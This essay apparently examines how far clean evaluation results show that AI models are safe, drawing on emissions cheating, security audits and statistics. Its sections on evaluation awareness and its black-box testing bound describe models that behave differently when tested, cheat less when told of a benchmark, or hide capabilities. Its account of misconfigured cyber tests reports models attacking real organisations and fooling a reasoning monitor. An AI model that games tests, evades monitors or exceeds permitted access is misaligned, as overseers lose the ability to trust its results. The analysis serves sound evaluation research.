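In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University fitted three diesel cars with portable instruments and drove them on ordinary roads. Two were Volkswagens that had passed a laboratory test in California but exceeded the emissions limit on the road by factors of roughly 5 to 35. The third car, from another maker, mostly stayed within the limit. It served as a negative control, showing that the road test didn't simply fail every diesel. Suppose, for illustration, that a road test flags 90% of cars rigged to pass the laboratory test and 10% of other cars. If the initial probability that a car is rigged is 50%, one clean drive would lower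 it to 10% and one bad drive would raise it to 90%.

### When capable and incapable models leave the same record

AI models can react to tests without anyone having programmed them to. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Models can also deliberately underperform on tests, sometimes without being told to. If a capable model would recognise every run and fail every task, just as an incapable model would, the likelihood ratio after n failures is

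1ⁿ = 1

whatever the sample size. With unintentional under-elicitation, more attempts or better tools may eventually bring the ability out. Here they may only produce more failures.

Occasional recognition weakens the evidence much less if it happens at random. Suppose a model behaves well whenever it notices a test, and it notices in a random 40% of runs. A thousand clean runs then provide as much evidence as 600 runs in which it noticed nothing, and the 95% upper bound on its rate of bad behaviour rises from 0.3% to 0.5%. But if the model notices the test on exactly those tasks where it would otherwise misbehave, the thousand runs provide no evidence against bad behaviour. The average rate at which a model notices tests can't distinguish these cases.

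Evaluators may also not know whether they are testing such a model. When they do not know, clean runs can lower the probability of danger only to a certain level, as with flaws that no auditor can see.

### How often models notice

Researchers measure awareness by searching a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, by asking it to tell tests from real use, or by looking for signs in its internal activity. For Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, the three methods give very different figures:

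| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Mentions that it may be in a test, without being asked | 9.8% of runs |
| Internal activity links awareness of a test to a concrete choice | 32% of transcripts |
| Tells real use from an imitation of it, when asked to compare the two | 95% of pairs |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports the first and last figures, which come from the UK AI Security Institute. The middle figure comes from a different set of scenarios, and *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes it from a later card.

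Evaluators need to know how often awareness changes the result, and none of these figures measures that. A model can notice a test without mentioning it. Comparing two transcripts when asked may also be easier than becoming suspicious in the middle of a task. Still, 95% is far above the 50% expected from guessing, and the same comparison gave 72% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 88% for Mythos 5.

Counts of how often a model says it suspects a test also depend on how the model talks. In *Evaluation Awareness*, hugobowne summarises a finding that Claude Mythos Preview made about 30% more such remarks than Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to Mythos Preview refusing more often and wording its refusals differently. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi points out that two measures of spoken awareness moved in opposite directions for that model.

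The internal measure is the share of transcripts that an AI judge scores at least 6 on a scale of 1 to 10, the level at which awareness seems to have shaped something the model did. It has risen from 32% for Opus 5 to 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. cheema reasonably complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed or in which direction.

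Models from other developers also recognise tests. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI compared six of its models in a safety test and in similar real work. Depending on the model, they voiced suspicion that they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, but also in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones, so they sometimes mistake real work for a test. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the research group Neo Research found evaluation awareness in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

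Developers openly admit they are unsure how far to trust their results, and outside reviewers have similar doubts. In its 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic accepts that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. In August the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, and its main disagreement was that evaluation awareness might have made the alignment assessment less sensitive. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed.

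Willison quotes Anthropic's October 2025 system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, which left out the full results for three extreme scenarios, including blackmail, because the model so often said it was being tested.

### Noticing a test and hiding a capability

A model that notices a test doesn't necessarily behave better in it. In an OpenAI test of whether models respect warnings, all six OpenAI models did worse than in comparable real work, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Runs in which the model correctly guessed the test's purpose succeeded 61.3% of the time. The rate was 22.8% when it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because it took the warnings for a trick. OpenAI's researchers caution that the test cases matched the real ones only approximately.

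Another experiment found a more worrying change, in which a model cheated less when told it was being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut that amounted to cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when one added line said that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. A test that Fable 5.2 recognised could therefore understate its cheating by a factor of about five. But this was a few days' work on a single task, which peralice calls very tentative, and being told about a test is different from noticing one.

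These experiments show changes in how models behave, but there is much less evidence that models conceal what they can do. Anthropic looked for deliberate underperformance in 850 transcripts from dangerous-capability evaluations of Opus 5 and near-final versions of it. An AI grader flagged 18. In 16 of those, the model had found a way to exploit the scoring for a higher score but declined to use it. Anthropic found no underperformance that would have affected the results.

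By the rule of three, finding no cases in 850 transcripts would put the rate below 0.35%, but only for underperformance that the grader could recognise from a transcript. The grader may not recognise most underperformance, since in the auditing exercise by Taylor and colleagues, people with far more time per model initially missed one of two models built to underperform.

For now, evaluation awareness casts more doubt on clean results about behaviour than about capability. METR's problem with GPT-5.6 Sol was that cheating had raised its scores. This could change, and the evidence from a model that concealed its abilities well would look much like the 850 transcripts.

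### A limit on tests that see only outputs

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, works out how badly such a model could mislead a tester. Srivastava considers a model with a hidden switch that comes on for at most a fraction ε of test queries, but for at least a fraction δ of queries in real use. While the switch is off, the model's outputs are identical to a safe model's. The tester draws m queries independently from the test's usual mix, sees only the outputs, and never sees real use.

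With probability (1 − ε)ᵐ, none of the test queries turns the switch on. The tester then has exactly the same record for the safe model and the unsafe one. If L is the extra harm per query when the switch is on, on a scale from 0 to 1, the true risks of the two models differ by at least δL. No single estimate can be close to both. It must be wrong by at least half the gap on average, and Srivastava's proof settles for half of that again. For at least one of the two models, the expected error is therefore no smaller than

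(δL ÷ 4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ

Suppose the switch comes on in one test query in 1,000 but in half of real queries, and that L is 1. After 100 test queries, the minimum error is 11 percentage points. A tester needs 2,996 queries for a 95% chance of turning the switch on at least once, which again follows the rule of three. If the switch came on in only one test query in a billion, the minimum error would still be 12.5 points after 100,000 queries.

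Volkswagen's cars nearly meet these assumptions. The laboratory test never included ordinary driving, so ε was almost zero, while δ was almost 1. The researchers avoided the bound by measuring emissions on the road.

The result is much weaker for testers who choose each query in the light of earlier answers. Srivastava scatters the triggers so evenly that every query has the same chance of hitting one, but this makes them equally rare in real use. The minimum error becomes

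(εL ÷ 4) × (1 − mε)

which is about 0.02 percentage points for 100 queries in the first example. To make a trigger common in use but impossible for a clever tester to find, the paper needs someone who holds a secret cryptographic key and supplies the triggers after release. That describes sabotage, like Irvine's hidden login, better than a habit picked up in training.

Real models probably satisfy only some of the assumptions. A model that can tell real use from an imitation 95% of the time has the information it would need to behave differently in tests. But real models also voice suspicions that they are being tested and sometimes misbehave in tests, so their outputs are not identical to a safe model's. Developers can also read a model's reasoning and watch it in use, while the bound assumes they can do neither. Srivastava says that the bounds don't imply that typical trained models behave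 this way. The paper is a single-author preprint with errors in some later results, but the first bound is simple enough to check by hand. It proves that tests of outputs alone can't guarantee safety in the worst case, but not how likely that case is.

### More realistic tests

A model that can't tell a test from real use can't change its behaviour for the test. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues built an imitation of a coding assistant's working environment inside an AI company. None of the four models they tested could reliably tell the imitation's output from real deployment data, and they found no confirmed sabotage of safety research. But Claude Opus 4.5 Preview and Sonnet 4.5 could distinguish the evaluation scenarios from real deployment when asked, so a realistic environment doesn't help much if the task itself looks like a test.

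OpenAI warns that a test environment that convinces one generation of models may look artificial to the next, according to Infobae. Models can recognise even a replay of a real conversation as a test if a simulated tool returns something inconsistent. The UK institute got its 95% figure for Opus 5 after applying new methods to make its tests realistic, though it had also found better ways of asking the question.

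Discarding the runs in which a model says it suspects a test is also not enough, because the model may have noticed the test without saying so. Anthropic acknowledges this about its own choice of case studies.

A test can also mislead even if the model doesn't recognise it as a test. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) criticise tests that describe a situation and ask a model what it would do. In one example, the question states that the model will be replaced tomorrow and asks whether it would secretly copy itself. A working agent would have to piece that fact together from emails, lunch plans and a fire-safety policy, and could act through real tools instead of choosing yes or no. They admit that their evidence is preliminary and that it is still an open question whether the answers predict what agents do.

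### Observation in use

Monitoring a model at work is the closest equivalent to road measurement. Anthropic monitored Opus 5 inside the company and found that fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs involved attempts to bypass safety classifiers or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately. Kumari reports that Anthropic wants to use this kind of monitoring to support an argument that doesn't depend on realistic tests.

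But monitoring finds problems only after a system is in use. Volkswagen had been selling the cars for more than four years when the researchers tested them on the road. With a capability such as helping to make a weapon, waiting until someone uses it would defeat the purpose of testing. Ordinary use may also never call for the capability, so its absence from the records is weak evidence that the model lacks it. Anthropic also concedes that models may understand its monitoring better than its researchers think.

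### Inspecting internal states

Inspecting a model's internal activity could reveal awareness of a test that the model doesn't voice. For Opus 5, Anthropic used a tool that translates this activity into short phrases. While checking expenses in one task, the model noticed that it might count a receipt twice. In its written reasoning, it planned to include both charges and mention the overlap. The tool's translations at the same point included "maybe the grader is lenient", although nothing in the prompt mentioned a grader. The final answer included both charges in the total but didn't mention the overlap.

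This is good evidence that written reasoning can leave out something relevant, but it doesn't show how often that happens. Anthropic applied the tool mainly to transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged and to an earlier version of the model. The phrases are also another system's interpretation of the activity and may be wrong.

Researchers can also suppress the internal signs of awareness and rerun the test. If the model then misbehaves more, or correctly answers questions it previously got wrong, awareness probably affected the original result. Anthropic included such experiments in its card for Claude Opus 4.6, one of them on biology knowledge. The method directly addresses cheema's complaint, but suppression may also change other things. In AuditBench, altering models' internal activity to make them more honest led them to confess to faults they didn't have.

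Srivastava shows that inspection could in principle avoid the limit on output tests, because a probe that reads the switch doesn't have to wait for a harmful answer. Srivastava's calculation assumes that testers know how often the probe is right and have samples from real use. It also uses every sample to estimate harm when the switch is on, even though the switch is on in only some of them, so the recommended sample size is too small. Researchers could measure the probe's accuracy on positive controls, but awareness they trained into a model may be easier to read than awareness that arose on its own.

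## What a report entitles its reader to conclude, and for how long

Most people who rely on an audit or evaluation never see the test. A customer gets a summary of a penetration test, a government department buys a certified product, and a regulator reads a *system card*, in which an AI developer describes a model and its test results. What these readers can conclude depends on what the testers covered, which version they tested, how hard they tried, what they left out and who paid them.

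### Audit reports, certificates and system cards

Clients of security firms often want a report without findings to show their own customers. *Misinterpreted*, a blog post by the security firm Include Security, warns that a clean report may mean only that the scope was narrow, the time short, the test environment only partly working, the source code unavailable or the testers weak. The firm prefers a thorough test that finds flaws, followed by a second report confirming that they were fixed. It sells thorough tests, so it stands to gain from this advice.

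Common Criteria is an international scheme in which licensed laboratories evaluate security products. A certificate covers one product in a stated configuration, usually measured against a *protection profile*, a list of requirements for that kind of product. Anyone can propose a profile, so a buyer has to read it to learn what the certificate shows. The configuration can also be narrow. *System Evaluation and Assurance* notes that under an older American scheme, Windows NT earned its security rating only for workstations without disks.

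Under Common Criteria, the vendor pays the laboratory. Writing in 2008, Anderson thought this encouraged vendors to shop around for the laboratory that asked the fewest questions, charged the least or finished soonest, although a careless laboratory could lose its licence. He contrasts this with a scheme NASA used for crewed space flight, in which a competitor of the builder checked the software and earned more for each bug it found. That checker had a financial reason to find bugs, so a clean result from it is better evidence than one from a laboratory the vendor chose.

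AI developers mostly choose their own tests and write their own system cards. Much safety testing still takes place inside the companies, according to Business Standard, an Indian newspaper. Developers' reports also leave out basic figures. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one result reported with both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of trials.

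| | Code audit | Common Criteria certificate | AI system card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Components the client and auditors agreed on | Requirements in the protection profile | Risks and tests the developer chose |
| Version | Usually one version of the code | One product in a stated configuration | A named model, sometimes several versions of it |
| Effort | Working days, if the report gives them | An assurance level | Number of trials, for some tests |
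| Typical exclusions | Later changes, connected systems | Other configurations, staff and procedures | Later tools and training, harms nobody tested for |
| Who pays | Usually the developer | The vendor | The developer |

### "We found none", "we rule out" and "we cannot rule out"

Suppose evaluators give a model 520 independent prompts and see no harmful answer. They can truthfully write any of these sentences:

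- We found no harmful answers.
- We rule out, with 95% confidence, a harm rate above 0.57% on prompts like these.
- We cannot rule out a harm rate of 1 in 1,000.

The first sentence describes what happened and leaves the reader to work out what it means. The second states a conclusion, and the number and the words "prompts like these" limit it to what the test supports. Without them, "we rule out harmful answers" would be a universal claim, which no sample can prove.

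"We cannot rule out" is the hardest phrase to interpret, because it is true both before any testing and after extensive testing that left a small doubt. A developer may write it out of caution about a remote possibility or because several tests came close to the danger threshold. Readers need to know what the evaluators could not rule out and how probable they think it is.

### The expectation gap in accounting

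Accountants have argued for half a century about a similar problem, the audit expectation gap. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) describes it as the distance between what auditors can verify and what users of financial statements expect. An auditor promises only reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no misstatement large enough to matter, but an investor may think a clean audit means that nobody at the company has committed fraud.

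Brenda Porter's 1993 study attributed the gap between what people expect of auditors and what they think they get to three causes: expectations that no auditor could reasonably meet, standards that require too little, and auditors who fall short of the standards. Each cause needs a different remedy. Clearer wording in a report helps only with unreasonable expectations, such as the belief that ten audits of Euler Finance meant ten checks of its newest function. If the standards allow a week's work on a million lines of code, explaining this to the customer doesn't make the code safer.

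Accountants also have fixed wording for different amounts of work. After a full audit, they give an opinion that the accounts are fair. After a limited review, they write that nothing has come to their attention to suggest otherwise. A reader who knows the convention can tell from the wording roughly how much the accountant checked. "We found no vulnerabilities" has no such agreed meaning and could follow an afternoon's scan or a year's work.

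*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) borrows from accounting in another way, proposing that outside assessors examine both how an organisation builds and checks an AI system and what the system does. It supplies interview questions and a report template. The researchers have so far tried this on two systems, one that tags business documents and one that helps a public agency allocate housing, and interviewed six experts about it. Evidence about process can show whether anyone would have noticed and recorded a capability, but not that the model lacks it.

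### How clean results expire

A clean result describes a system at one time, and a later change to the system can make the result out of date. In 2010, FFmpeg's developers reorganised their code and turned an old mistake into a vulnerability. A change in the system's surroundings can have the same effect. For example, the rating for Windows NT stopped applying once the owner added a disk.

A product can also become less secure without changing, because attackers improve. Anderson's example is a lock that a laboratory certified because it resisted picking for ten minutes. Ten years later, thieves with better picks might open it in two or three. They might also open it by *bumping* (striking a specially cut key in the lock), which the laboratory's standard doesn't cover. Testing the lock again under the old standard would reveal its weakness to picking but not to bumping. Insurers' laboratories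 in Germany have withdrawn certificates as attacks improved, while American ones have been reluctant to, perhaps for fear of lawsuits.

AI evaluation results can go out of date within weeks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", which takes 32 steps to take over completely and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer *checkpoint*, or saved version, of the model finished in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer checkpoint also completed a second network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

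The rise from 3 to 6 is weak evidence of improvement on its own. If both checkpoints had the same success rate and completed nine attempts between them, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time. The Cooling Tower result is much clearer, because a single completion refutes the claim that no model can do it.

Two checkpoints were both publicly called Mythos Preview. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, some published benchmark results describe the early version, which was about as good at cyberattacks as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while the companies in Anthropic's Project Glasswing received the much stronger April version. People who disagreed about how good Mythos Preview was at times had different versions in mind. If a system card gives only the product name, readers can't be sure which version the evaluators tested.

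The figures also depend on the test conditions. The Decoder notes that AISI's first test had a limit of 100 million tokens, or word-pieces, and that the models were still improving when they reached it. A higher limit would probably have raised the success rate. But the test network had no defenders or security monitoring, so a well-guarded company should be harder to attack.

AISI's trend estimates give some idea of how long a claim about the best current models might last. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. Suppose a dangerous task is four times as long as any that current models can complete. Models would reach it after two doublings, which take 16 months on the first estimate and just over 9 on the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded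 both trends. An expiry date on such a claim is therefore useful, but evaluators should be ready to bring it forward.

### When the test itself was faulty

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its stored test runs for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environments connected. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the environments, had known. The two organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed the attacks either.

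This also affects what the tests can show about capability. In at least two of the exercises, the model turned to the internet after it had trouble reaching the target it was supposed to attack. If a model can't reach the target, its failure is weak evidence about its skill. Six runs are a tiny share of 141,006, but the review was meant to find break-ins and didn't count how many other results the fault had distorted.

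In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic found a set of runs that its first review had missed, including a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as serious.

This clean result comes with an unusually good description of its scope, and the four known incidents served as positive controls. But with only four controls, a search that finds them all could still miss up to 53% of such incidents (at 95% confidence). Those four may also be easier than average to find, since Anthropic's earlier searches had already found them.

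Keeping the transcripts also let Anthropic correct its interpretation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. Its researchers later restarted the models from points in the saved transcripts and varied the evidence that the targets were real. Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking when this evidence was stronger, and stopped only when it was unmistakable. Anthropic now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. It concedes that its audits before release had not indicated misalignment this serious.

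Software faults can distort results less dramatically. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, checked their own method of testing whether safety benchmarks measure what they should. For one model and benchmark, their program could read only 44% of the answers and counted the other 56% as wrong. In a dangerous-capability test, a fault like this would make a capable model look harmless. They also introduced a new bug while fixing an old one, and caught it only by inspecting the scores for individual answers. The case study covers only two models and five benchmarks, but it shows that a reader can't detect such faults from the published totals.

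A commentary in SC Media, a cybersecurity publication, proposes that every evaluation run leave a "receipt" recording the version of the test environment, its actual network access, the permitted targets, the settings of the model and its safeguards, the date, and where the evidence is stored. It also proposes that contracts require evaluators to notify every customer whose tests used a faulty environment, whoever discovers the fault. According to Irregular, the incidents its customers disclosed came from one problem in one test scenario, so a fault found by one customer can affect several.

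### What the law requires and what evaluators can check

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Their providers must evaluate them, carry out and document adversarial testing, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft and tampering. Li and colleagues point out that the Article doesn't prescribe a particular academic benchmark. Providers can therefore comply by running very different tests, so a reader can infer little about the strength of a clean result from compliance alone.

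Seth and Sankarapu compare 21 governance instruments, including laws, standards, voluntary codes and a vetoed bill, with the access that outside evaluators usually get. They ask whether an evaluator could independently check the safety claims that each instrument depends on:

| Rating | Instruments |
|---|---|
| Evaluators can routinely check some claims and partly check others | 1 |
| Evaluators could check the claims in part, given better access | 16 |
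| Checking would need access that evaluators don't have | 3 |
| Not rated | 1 |

Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit and questionnaire that focuses on properties such as bias and robustness to specified inputs, received the best rating. California's SB 53, which requires developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report critical incidents within 15 days, received one of the three worst. A developer can meet these duties with documents it writes itself. Seth and Sankarapu argue that the documents mean little unless somebody can verify, for example, that the model has no hidden objectives, and behavioural tests can't verify that if such objectives don't show in the model's behaviour during testing.

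The ratings are partly the researchers' judgement, and they checked only four of the 21 entries against the original legal texts. South Korea's AI law got a better rating than SB 53, although the table lists the same kinds of evidence for both. The low rating for SB 53 depends on a claim about hidden objectives that the researchers regard as implicit in the law. The exact counts therefore deserve little weight. The researchers' distinction between complying with a law and proving a safety claim is sound and doesn't depend on the counts.

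They recommend that laws separate claims that behavioural tests can support, such as a limit on measured bias, from claims that a hidden property is absent. For the second kind, they propose a voluntary pilot in which outsiders also examine a model's internal activity. The developer couldn't lower the pilot's minimum standards, and the results would be published even if the check failed. They think parts of this are feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not yet for the largest models.

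### How much evidence a decision needs

A regulator or developer eventually has to decide whether to release a system. Kaur derives the necessary strength of evidence from the costs of the two possible mistakes. If L is the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of delaying a safe one, release is worthwhile only when the odds that the model is unsafe are no higher than 1 ÷ L. A clean result must therefore have a likelihood ratio of at most

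τ = 1 ÷ (L × prior odds)

Suppose releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, and the odds that the model is unsafe start out even. To justify release, the test must cut those odds a hundredfold, to a probability of about 1%. If "unsafe" means a given harm rate and "safe" means half that rate, this takes 915 clean trials when the unsafe rate is 1 in 100, and 92,097 when it is 1 in 10,000.

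The number of clean trials needed depends heavily on the prior. For the 1-in-100 rate, someone who initially saw a 10% chance that the model was unsafe would need 478, while someone who saw a 90% chance would need 1,351. Anyone who started below 1% would need none. A developer who can choose the prior after seeing the results can therefore justify almost any decision, which is a good reason to publish both the prior and the cost ratio in advance.

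Kaur keeps the cost ratio at 100 for every harm rate. That makes sense if a single harmful answer could be disastrous. For more ordinary harms, a model that causes harm a hundredth as often does about a hundredth of the damage, so the cost ratio should fall and fewer trials would be enough.

### An overclaim and its replacement

Kaur's reporting template has 22 fields, to be filled in for each kind of harm. Here are the most important ones for an invented test of whether a model helps criminals break into company networks:

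| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trials | 1,000 prompts, one answer each |
| Harmful answers found | 0 |
| Repetition among prompts | 100 templates with ten variants each, correlation 0.1 |
| Effective sample size | About 526 |
| Check on the automatic marker | It recognised 45 of 50 known harmful answers |
| Required likelihood ratio | 0.01 (cost ratio 100, even prior odds) |
| Achieved ratio, for harm rates of 1% and 0.5% | About 0.07 |

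After the correction for similar prompts, the 1,000 clean trials cut the odds about fourteenfold instead of a hundredfold, even though they exceed the 915 required. A reader who saw only "1,000 prompts, no harmful answers" could not have known this.

Kaur says developers already hold all the data the template requires. That seems optimistic, since the template requires the test's detection and false-alarm rates, and measuring these takes separate experiments on control models. The template also has no field for the exact checkpoint, the test environment, who paid or when the result expires.

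Suppose the developer's draft report contains this sentence:

> Testing confirmed that our model does not help criminals break into company networks.

The test supports something narrower:

> In September 2026, our own staff sent 1,000 requests for help breaking into company networks to version 3.1 of the model, with its usual safeguards on. Our automatic marker found no harmful answers. Allowing for similarities among the prompts and for the marker's mistakes, we rule out a rate of harmful answers above about 0.6% on such requests, with 95% confidence. We did not test attackers who adapt their requests or retrain the model. We will repeat the test after any change to the model or its safeguards, and by March 2027 at the latest.

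The replacement is much longer and less reassuring, which is probably why developers seldom write this way. But it lets a reader calculate what an attacker with 1,000 attempts might achieve and notice when the statement is out of date.

### What a safety case adds

The invented test did not meet its threshold, but instead of running more prompts, the developer could limit access to customers it has checked, monitor their use and block suspicious requests. If these measures made a wrong release a tenth as harmful, the cost ratio would fall from 100 to 10. The maximum acceptable likelihood ratio would then rise to 0.1, and the test's 0.07 would be low enough.

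A safety case sets out this kind of reasoning. As Clymer and colleagues describe it, developers first define the whole system and the setting where it will operate, then list the outcomes they must prevent. They justify their assumptions about the setting, such as that nobody can steal the model's weights. They then estimate the risk from each part of the system and from the parts acting together. A clean result supports an inability argument. If that isn't strong enough, the developers can make a *control argument*, that the safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model could cause it.

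The safeguards also need evidence that they work, and they may fail for the same reason as the test. Anthropic checked which of its defences would have stopped the incidents in its misconfigured tests. Its newest monitors, which can block actions as they happen, caught such behaviour reliably. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's claims to be in a simulation also misled the monitor. As with auditors who share a blind spot, a second defence adds little if the same mistake can defeat both.

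For ordinary software, companies also rely on fast repairs and on *bug bounties*, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws, much as NASA's scheme pays people for findings. An unclaimed bounty is another clean result with an unknown detection rate, since the company rarely knows how many skilled people looked for flaws.

A calculation by Anderson shows the limits of this approach. Suppose a large program has a million bugs and each takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one a year. A defender who tests for 10 million hours will find about 10,000, but has only a 1% chance of having found the attacker's bug. Real bugs are less independent than this, and one repair can remove a whole class of them. Still, Anderson concludes that a defender can't rely on a large, complex product alone, and should put a component simple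 enough to verify between it and anything valuable. Repairs help most once someone has noticed an attack, so they depend on monitoring.

Clymer and colleagues want a safety case to cover a fixed period, after which the developer has to make the case again. During that period, auditors would keep checking the safety case's assumptions and withdraw approval if new evidence contradicted them. They also suggest a "risk case", in which critics argue that the system is dangerous. These critics would have reason to ask which checkpoint the evaluators tested, or whether the test environment was really offline.
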